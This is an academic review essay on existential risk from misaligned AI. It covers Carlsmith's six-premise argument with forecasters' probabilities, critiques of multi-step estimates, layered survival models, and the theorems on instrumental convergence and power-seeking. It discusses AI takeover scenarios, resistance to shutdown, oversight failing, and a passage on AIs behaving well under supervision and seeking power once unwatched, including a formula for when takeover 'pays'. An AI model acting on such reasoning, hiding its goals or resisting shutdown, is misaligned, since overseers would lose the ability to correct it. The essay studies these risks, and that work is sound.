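Some of these definitions depend on who is in charge, so they do not clearly cover a human dictator with perfectly obedient AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe loss of autonomy and loss of control as things that AI systems do to people, so neither quite fits. Humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense either, because he counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation. He recognises that the dictator would disempower everybody else, but sets such cases aside to study AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people for humanity to have it.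 Ord's unrecoverable dystopia covers the case, provided that the regime is terrible. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a permanent dictator's world could range from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

None of these definitions refers to whether the AI's designers intended its goals. The good ruler may be misaligned if its makers wanted it only to give advice, but that doesn't determine whether its rule is an existential catastrophe.

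### Whether disempowerment is always catastrophic

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers a future in which misaligned AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that this would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he has not thought about the question very much. His estimate is mostly a judgement about value, and some philosophers would dispute it.

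Bales mostly leaves the ethics aside, but he points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. He is also unsure what to say about the case where humans keep the Earth but AI systems have more influence over the galaxy. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, their greater influence might be just once they existed, but that would not mean we should create them.

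Whether losing that wider civilisation would be an existential catastrophe depends heavily on how one values it. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives covers only the Earth. He estimates that there could be at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length if civilisation spreads through space and runs minds on computers. By that estimate, people who kept the Earth and lost everything else would have lost almost all of humanity's potential, unless the AI civilisation was also valuable. Cappelen and colleagues would not count this loss as existential, as long as the people on Earth remained free.

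The more radical challenge is that our successors might be better than us. Greaves thinks that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient species or AI replaced us. Even replacement by an AI without feelings might not be a catastrophe, if that AI created large numbers of beings with good lives.

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should bring such a replacement about. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and other human failings. Most people, he notes, think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet. But our policies affect who will be born, so many of the people who suffered would owe their existence to the policy. The wrong therefore cannot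 be that we made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and Shiller concludes that it must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. He argues that if we have a reason not to choose the worse future for our own gain, we also have a reason to choose a much better one when doing so requires little sacrifice. Land, energy and effort are limited, and he thinks they could support better lives if we devoted them to artificial beings.

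He does not want anyone to die for this replacement or to force it on people who object. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He says that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but he does not say that it would be wrong to keep having children. He answers the objection that human imperfections give life its depth by saying that we could make the successors imperfect too.

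Given these limits, his argument offers little comfort about an AI takeover. A takeover would use the force he rules out, and a system with unintended goals would have no particular reason to fill the world with happy beings. The paperclip maximiser would leave successors of a sort, but we have no reason to expect them to enjoy anything.

A system that really cared about well-being might be just as dangerous to us. *Absolutist AI* (2023) supposes that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million "super-beneficiaries" ten times happier, producing a hundred thousand times as much happiness. An AI trained to maximise well-being might well see replacing us as an improvement. The paper treats this as a catastrophe and considers training the AI to act as though some group of humans was worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. But an AI that accepted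 this false premise might look for an explanation, decide that human DNA was what mattered, and replace us with creatures that had our DNA but no feelings.

One objection to the case for successors is that they might not be conscious. Shiller acknowledges that artificial consciousness is perhaps his most controversial assumption. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological intelligence. That future could be enormously wealthy and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to benefit, and he classes it as a flawed realisation.

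Another reply is that other things matter besides well-being. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes justice, science, the arts, particular cultures and the lives of our children and grandchildren. Continuity matters to this project as it does to a single life. On that view, a happier population of strangers would not make up for ending the project. Successors who carried on our science and traditions might preserve more of it, although Adams's emphasis on children and grandchildren suggests that part of what matters would still be lost.

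Lavazza and Vilaça take a position between these. They propose creating silicon-based successors with human-like thinking for a time when the Earth can no longer support life like ours. In their 2024 reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, they accept that trying to avoid human extinction may be more helpful than making digital successors. They propose the successors as a fallback in case humanity cannot survive, and do not treat them as a reason to let humanity die out.

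Person-affecting views, which some philosophers hold, raise a different doubt about whether extinction is bad, with or without successors. On these views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. If people stopped having children, the people never born would not exist to be deprived of anything, so creating fewer people would seem to wrong nobody. Greaves notes that extinction's badness follows quite naturally from adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, but is much less clear on person-affecting views. This also causes trouble for her own definition, which uses extinction as the yardstick for other catastrophes and would need a different one if extinction is not very bad.

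Shiller's climate argument is one reply to this. If an act can be wrong only when it makes a particular person worse off, it is hard to say why it is wrong to leave a ruined planet to people who would not otherwise have existed. A defender of the person-affecting view could reply that creating people with miserable lives is bad for them, even though not creating them would be bad for no one. That reply has some force, but it does not explain why it would be wrong to leave people a planet where life is worse than it could have been but still worth living.

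The person-affecting view may permit a voluntary and comfortable decline, but an AI that killed people would still wrong everyone it killed. Greaves expects that even people untroubled by extinction would regard a permanent totalitarian regime as catastrophic, because people would have to live under it. Bostrom adds that advanced technology might allow very long lives, so a takeover could deprive each person alive at the time of far more than a few decades of life.

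We would be rash to stake humanity's future on any of these theories, including the ones that condemn replacement. Bostrom thinks we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Even if a reliable genie offered us any future we liked, we might choose one that looked ideal but was dismally flawed. This is a strong reason against handing over to successors soon, however good they look, because humanity could not change its mind after dying out. We would also lose very little by waiting if the future is as long as Bostrom supposes, since he regards a delay of several million years as brief. The same reasoning counts against the good ruler that nobody can remove, because its subjects could never correct a mistake that both they and the AI had missed.

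## The argument from misaligned AI to existential catastrophe

Even if permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, misaligned AI would cause it only if somebody built a system capable of taking power, the system tried to take it, and everyone else failed to stop it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) turns these steps into six premises and gives a probability for each. He published it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He later restated the argument in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, written for an Oxford University Press collection.

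### The six premises

The argument is about AI agents that make plans, act on them, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. These agents also outperform the best humans at some kinds of work that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, but "strategic agents" is easier to remember. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern what happens by 2070.

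1. Possibility: people will be able to build strategic agents at an affordable cost.
2. Incentives: developers will have strong reasons to do so.
3. Alignment difficulty: agents that avoid unintended power-seeking in practice will be much harder to build than agents that don't avoid it but still look good enough to use.
4. Power-seeking: some agents in use will seek power in ways nobody intended, and the damage will exceed a trillion dollars in total.
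5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until nearly all humans have lost power for good.
6. Catastrophe: losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe.

The third premise is the claim about misalignment. It is narrower than the usual definitions because it counts only unintended power-seeking, so chatbots that flatter their users have no bearing on it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates two claims that Carlsmith combines here, one about misalignment and the other about the tendency of misaligned systems to seek power. This is useful because someone could accept the first and reject the second.

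The premise also compares the difficulty of building aligned agents with that of building misaligned agents that still seem worth using. It could be true even if alignment were only moderately difficult, provided that such misaligned agents were much easier to build. Nor would the premise have to be true if perfect alignment were impossible, because an agent that would seize power in some bizarre situation does no harm if that situation never arises, and companies may refuse to use agents that fail ordinary safety tests.

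The first two premises are needed because a system as limited as a spam filter can't take over anything, even if it has the wrong goal. The fourth is that people will use misaligned agents and suffer serious harm, and the fifth is that governments, companies and other AI systems will fail to contain these agents. The sixth is a value judgement.

### What the numbers imply

Carlsmith puts the first premise at 65%, based on his forecast of AI progress and on research by his colleagues. He puts the second at 80%, because many valuable tasks seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider world. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do those tasks instead.

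He gives only a 40% probability to alignment being difficult. He expects perfect alignment to be very hard, but is much less sure how hard it will be to build agents that behave acceptably in the situations they actually meet. Penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. A misaligned agent could pass testing by pretending to be aligned, but he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking for.

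If the third premise is true, there are AI agents that are attractive to use but dangerous. Carlsmith thinks it 65% likely that careless users will then let them do a trillion dollars of damage, though smaller accidents might prompt an adequate response first. He puts the chance that this leads to permanent human disempowerment at 40%. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and damage on that scale could occur without humans losing control. He gives 95% to the last premise, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

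The product of the six figures is about 5.1%. Changing some of them shows how much each part of the argument contributes.

| Premises treated as certain | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 12.8% |
| Possibility and incentives | 9.9% |
| All three | 24.7% |

Someone who became certain that alignment was difficult, and kept Carlsmith's other figures, would put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 13%. The other 87% covers futures in which nobody builds strategic agents in time, the agents do limited harm, or people regain control. The third row is closer to our present situation. Companies already compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two premises now look close to certain.

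These figures are illustrations, not updated forecasts. The arithmetic is legitimate because each later figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But whatever made us certain of one premise would probably change our estimates for the others. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates allowed developers fifty years to learn how to control what AI systems aim at. If strategic agents arrive decades before 2070, developers will have much less time, and 40% may be too low for alignment difficulty. It may also be too high, because the agents now arriving were developed from language models that understand instructions far better than most people expected in 2021.

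Carlsmith considered his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded 5% as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because it could happen even if a premise were false, for instance if somebody built dangerous agents out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The calculation excluded catastrophes from misuse or from misaligned AI that does not seek power.

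In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the individual premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he still puts the chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity in double digits. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's argument. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

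| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking with over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried about misalignment than Carlsmith but less worried about catastrophe. Their first three figures multiply to 42%, against his 21%, so they thought it twice as likely that the world would have strategic agents that were hard to align. Their last three, which cover the steps from there to catastrophe, multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%.

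Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage for the superforecasters and a 14% chance for Carlsmith. They disagreed much more about what would happen next. Carlsmith thought that damage on this scale would lead to permanent disempowerment in 40% of cases, while the superforecasters thought it would do so in 5%. This disagreement was about whether people could recover, so an experiment that showed how often AI systems acquire unintended goals would have done little to settle it.

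Multiplying the forecasters' six figures gives about 0.2%, but their direct answer for the whole argument was 1%. This gap is not necessarily a mistake, because each figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the forecaster in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on another. Still, a fivefold difference between two estimates from the same survey is a good reason not to rely on either.

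Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The forecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far their record on shorter-term questions carried over to a question about 2070. He also doubted that forecasting skill helped much with the sixth premise, which is largely a matter of ethics. That doubt is reasonable, but the sixth premise doesn't account for the disagreement. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

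The estimates also depend on the deadline. The same forecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) arrives by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that it would arrive by then. All these figures date from the first half of 2023, so they reflect what careful outsiders thought before most of the recent progress in AI agents.

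### Whether a long chain makes the total too low

Soares (2021) argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the multi-step form of Carlsmith's argument lowers its final probability estimate. He says people who want to sound reasonable tend to give every step a probability near a half. If each is exactly one half, multiplying six steps gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, while multiplying three gives 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many steps the author divides the argument into.

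Soares tried this on himself. He got 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with all six steps, though his beliefs about AI had not changed in between. He thought both figures were too low. Carlsmith also published a three-step version, which again came to about 5%. That is weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately made the two versions agree.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to imagine this properly. Suppose the world is either competent or incompetent at handling AI, with even odds. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 10% chance in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one. Someone who considers each step alone will give it a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably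 incompetent, so the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest almost 90%. The correct probability of all six is about 27%.

Carlsmith accepts that hidden common causes could have this effect, but he doubts that they are that strong here. How easy alignment is, for instance, seems to have little to do with how early the technology arrives or how well governments respond. He also points out that some predictions do need many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, breaking this into steps is the right way to see how unlikely it is.

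Soares's deeper objection is that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring several conditions, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. One could equally list conditions for survival. Perhaps humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers work on the problem seriously and competently. Soares suggests that a cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that we might well survive without meeting all three. For example, a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. This seems right, and it means that 22.5% is too low for anyone who assigns those three probabilities. Carlsmith likewise admits that catastrophe does not strictly require all six of his own premises.

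Eli Lifland makes a related objection in a response collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Lifland would like people to think about AI the way players of strategy board games think about which positions would put them safely ahead. In Lifland's view, safety requires a stable situation in which no company or government will release an agent that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to consider whether one agent or group of agents would succeed, so readers may forget how many developers there are and how many chances each has to go wrong. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%.

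Carlsmith worried that a full account of winning would cover too much, including misuse and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that those were outside the project but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Whether catastrophe or safety should be modelled as the outcome that requires clearing a series of obstacles depends partly on the period in question. An AI agent that tries to take over has to overcome many obstacles, and a single effective defence may stop it. But other agents may try later, and only one has to succeed for humans to lose control permanently. Modelling catastrophe as a chain of obstacles therefore suits a forecast about one system or a few years better than a forecast about a whole century. Carlsmith's forecast runs to 2070, which falls between these cases, so it is less clear which model suits it.

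Short arguments can hide weak steps. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends four premises about the period up to 2100: that it will be practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity; that if this is possible, someone will build it; that powerful misaligned AI will be among the results; and that such AI will try to disempower us. Dung then concludes that if AI can disempower humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

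That last step depends on what "capable" means. A burglar may be capable of robbing a house and still fail because the owner comes home. If Dung means that the AI could defeat whatever defences people and other AI systems had in place, the conclusion follows, but his first premise then includes nearly everything in Carlsmith's fifth. If he means only that the AI could win in favourable conditions, the attempt may fail. The superforecasters also doubted this step most, so an argument that gives it only half a sentence is likely to persuade people more than it should.

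The argument should be split into steps at the points where reasonable people disagree, because this shows which belief makes someone's overall probability high or low. Splitting it further mainly gives people more steps at which to guess a probability of about one half.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues begin with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity or end its autonomy. They then ask how either premise could fail and identify four main ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years.

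In the first, a technical plateau, the science proves too difficult for anyone to build AI powerful enough to threaten us. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this partly because such AI need not be superintelligent. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough.

In the second, which they call a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold for thousands of years, even though every company and country would have a reason to break it. They think the most likely cause would be an accident that was large, clearly the fault of AI, and hard to blame on a detail engineers could fix. Accidents have held back nuclear power in this way, but no one has banned cars, even though they kill more than a million people a year.

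The third way of surviving is alignment, which here means only that the goals of extremely powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity. Systems that cared only about mathematics and left us alone would count as aligned in this sense, even if their designers had wanted obedient workers. A system that obeyed a murderous user might not. Alignment in the usual sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving in this way.

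The last is oversight, in which dangerous systems exist but people reliably detect and disable them. Every method of oversight can fail, and over thousands of years even small risks add up. A safeguard with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. AI might help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to sometimes outpace them, and a single such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

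The paper treats the four as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. It calculates the probability of destruction by multiplying the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. It does this calculation for several imaginary people.

| Chance that each layer works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
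|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each layer and by a factor of 6,561 for destruction. Even one person who is unsure can end up with a wide range. Giving each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working leads to a probability of destruction between about 32% and 81%.

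Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower figure requires more confidence in the layers of defence than is justified. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the total risk under 5%, we must then believe that, if both plateaus failed, there would be a more than 75% chance that alignment or oversight, both untested, would save us.

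 That is a strong opinion to hold about two untested defences.

The calculation has some of the weaknesses that Soares found in Carlsmith's. It still requires every layer to fail before humanity is destroyed, so assigning 50% to each failure gives 6.25% with four layers, whereas assigning 50% to each of six premises gives 1.6%. The layers also affect one another, because better oversight can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe a safety measure that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. This is a reason to consider the layers together, though it doesn't justify allowing the smaller disaster.

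Alignment is one of the four layers, and its effect on the total risk depends on the other three. If alignment were certain to fail, the moderate optimist's estimate would double from 6.25% to 12.5%, while the strong optimist's would rise to only 0.1%. If alignment had a 90% chance of working, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall to 1.25%.

In *Defending Alignment*, a published commentary on the paper, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not ruled out a figure as high as 90%. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI workers to pursue the interests of some people against others, and so to come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that countries also have long-term goals, favour their own citizens and fight one another, but those facts alone don't show that countries will destroy humanity. To show that, we would need an account of how the conflict leads to destruction.

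The comparison is good, but it may not support as much optimism as Svarc wants. Countries consist of people and need them alive, whereas AI systems may not. It is also far from obvious that we should be 90% confident of surviving several thousand years of countries with nuclear weapons.

Svarc's criticism of the evidence is stronger. Cappelen and colleagues support their pessimism about training on human preferences with a list of almost a hundred alignment failures, but half of the examples are older than the technique. They also cite research on goal misgeneralisation, where one of the clearer examples is a language model that asks an unnecessary question before doing a sum. Svarc accepts that more worrying examples exist, but argues that somebody has to explain how such failures bear on whether an extremely powerful system would want to destroy humanity.

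He similarly objects that instrumental convergence does not show that an agent should always want more power, however much this harms others. Cappelen and colleagues would need a much stronger claim to threaten the alignment layer, namely that for a wide range of goals an AI might plausibly have, seeking power is its best course even when this destroys humanity. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises also need something close to that claim, at least for the agents that do the damage.

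## Whether unintended goals would lead AI to seek power over people

An AI whose wrong goal has nothing to do with power would need some other reason to attempt a takeover. The usual candidate is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means help with nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. One such means is self-preservation, since an agent that has been destroyed cannot fetch the coffee. Another is keeping its current goals, since it will probably not achieve them if somebody gives it different ones. Bostrom's list also includes greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

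Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. Later writers often sum up the whole list of instrumental goals as "power". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks this is reasonable, since survival, knowledge and resources all increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals.

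This form of argument is older than the worry about AI. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin compares it with John Rawls's claim that any reasonable person would want certain "primary goods", whatever their idea of a good life. Rawls used his claim to support principles of justice. Bostrom reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion because he also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent AI might therefore not care about people at all. Müller and Cannon object that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals, and might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

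### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge:

1. Power would help agents achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

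Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it, and only the claim about permanent disempowerment supports the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk. The other two could be true of an AI that asked its owners for a bigger computing budget.

Something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he cares less about the money than about the time it would take, and he might well fail. People who do pursue power usually seek only a limited amount. Thorstad hopes to get paid every month, which is a modest form of power-seeking, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect rather unappealing.

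An agent can gain power without taking any from people, as a researcher does by curing cancer, but this is harder when the agent and other people want different things. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that each has complete power over the choice. If they instead insist on different toppings, one friend's power limits the others'. Similarly, an AI with unintended goals wants something different from what people want, so it has some reason to reduce their power. The strength of that reason depends on what the AI wants and what it would have to do to get it.

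### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. The agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four end states is equally likely to be its favourite, so shutting down is best in one case out of four and staying on is best in the other three.

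The theorem applies to any assignment of rewards to states, not only random ones, and considers all the ways of shuffling those rewards. Whenever a shuffle makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other end states makes staying on best. Each shuffle that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with a different one that favours staying on, so shutdown can never be best in a majority of shuffles. The theorem proves that "most" reward functions favour staying on in this precise sense, but it does not give a general fraction.

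Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each end state's value is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A position that lets the agent choose among three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

Even in these small worlds, the more powerful position is not always the better choice. In one example, one route leads to three end states and a more direct route leads to two of those three. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is best for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

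The paper also applies its theory to the video game Pac-Man, without the usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a single "game over" state, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore lead a patient player to avoid the ghosts, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's real score.

The theorem covers agents that always choose perfectly, in worlds they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of perfect choice. Its result requires only that a decision-maker be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Many imperfect decision-making methods have this property.

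None of this shows that AI would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others. Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown matters mainly if an AI is already trying to take over, since it explains why people could not switch the AI off but not why the AI would try to take over. Gallow argues that disempowering people could leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with, so an AI that wanted to keep its options open might even prefer to leave people in charge of their own lives.

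### Dreamland

Thorstad also uses the counting method to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, going there is best under most reward functions. For example, if Dreamland offers nine end states and the ordinary world still offers three, going to Dreamland is best under three-quarters of reward functions.

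If the number of end states were a good guide to what an agent would do, developers could make most AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad expects defenders of the theorem to reply that a sophisticated agent would not be fooled, because nine ways of counting sheep are much the same. He has considerable sympathy for this reply, but if it is right, the number of end states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

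This is a good objection to counting states, but there is a reason to avoid shutdown that does not depend on the count. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing, so surviving keeps that option and adds others. Tarsney proves that when one set of options contains another, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept some risk to get it. Dreamland is not a counterexample, because an agent that goes there gives up everything it could have done outside.

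However, real choices rarely have this form. Most acts open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that no general ranking by power can then predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will prefer the first position, where it can always avoid that outcome, since in the second it would still face a one in six chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third.

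### Goals that come from training

Counting possible goals is also little help in predicting which goals training will produce. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most ways of rearranging the values among the options would favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor an AI system's training assigns values at random.

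Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who divide the universe into regions and give an agent a separate interest in each. He explains that the agent will strip a region of resources if it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. If the agent can lose at most 10 points in the region where people live, and would gain 11 points elsewhere by using that region's resources, it will take them. Thorstad replies that designers would naturally give the human region a large weight, and could easily do so. That would be true if people wrote down the system's goals, but developers of trained systems have no such weight to set, so they would have to get the same result through training.

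*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to account for training in the theory of power-seeking. It considers all the goals that would have led to the same behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

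Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that a trained agent faces a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or carry on. The values that its goal gives to these new states had no effect on its behaviour in training. Shuffling those values therefore produces another goal that fits the training equally well, and the counting works as before. If the agent could keep returning to any of n states by carrying on, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least three in four when there are three such states.

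The result requires an agent that cares a great deal about the future, rewards that are never negative, and new surroundings from which the agent cannot return to anything familiar. It also assumes that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit, which Thorstad disputes. CoinRun is some evidence for his view, because the agent's mistaken goal of going to the end of the level was a simple pattern in its training rather than an arbitrary shuffle of values. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training cannot by itself rule out resistance to shutdown later, but it does not establish a 75% probability for any real system.

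Bales and colleagues sensibly conclude that what matters is whether power would serve the goals future systems will actually have. Those goals may not be typical of all possible goals, because people's intentions, the training material and the limits of the technology will shape them.

### When an attempt to take over would pay

Suppose an AI agent does have an unintended goal that control over people would serve. It still has to decide whether to try for control or keep cooperating. Let p be the probability it gives to succeeding, and let S, F and C be how much it values success, failure and cooperation. An agent that maximises expected value will attempt a takeover only if

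p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and cooperation at 0.6. It then has a motive to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 60%. With a 10% chance, it would expect 0.1 from trying, so it cooperates. If the same agent were strong enough to have a 90% chance, it would expect 0.9 and have a motive to take over, even though its goal had not changed.

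| Situation | Success | Failure | Cooperation | Takeover pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Cooperation serves the agent's goal better | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Failure is worse for the agent | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| People plan to replace the agent soon | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| The agent also cares about people keeping power | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Never |

In the last case, the agent would value cooperation more than even certain success. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow for a similar case, in which AI systems want power but not strongly enough to seek humanity's extinction. Catastrophic underweighting and rapid swamping are two ways an agent could come to value success more than cooperation despite the harm to people.

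Bostrom pointed out that an AI's good behaviour could therefore be misleading. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, he imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and which cooperates with people because this gets it more decimals. Once it expected to get more by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Similarly, Ngo and colleagues expect that misaligned systems with large-scale goals would behave well as long as they thought supervisors would penalise them for misbehaving, and would seek power more directly once they noticed that training was over.

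The formula also shows why it is risky to estimate separately whether an AI would try to take over and whether it would succeed. A well-informed agent would try mainly when it expected to win, so its attempts would succeed more often than an average over all agents suggests. But an overconfident agent might try and fail.

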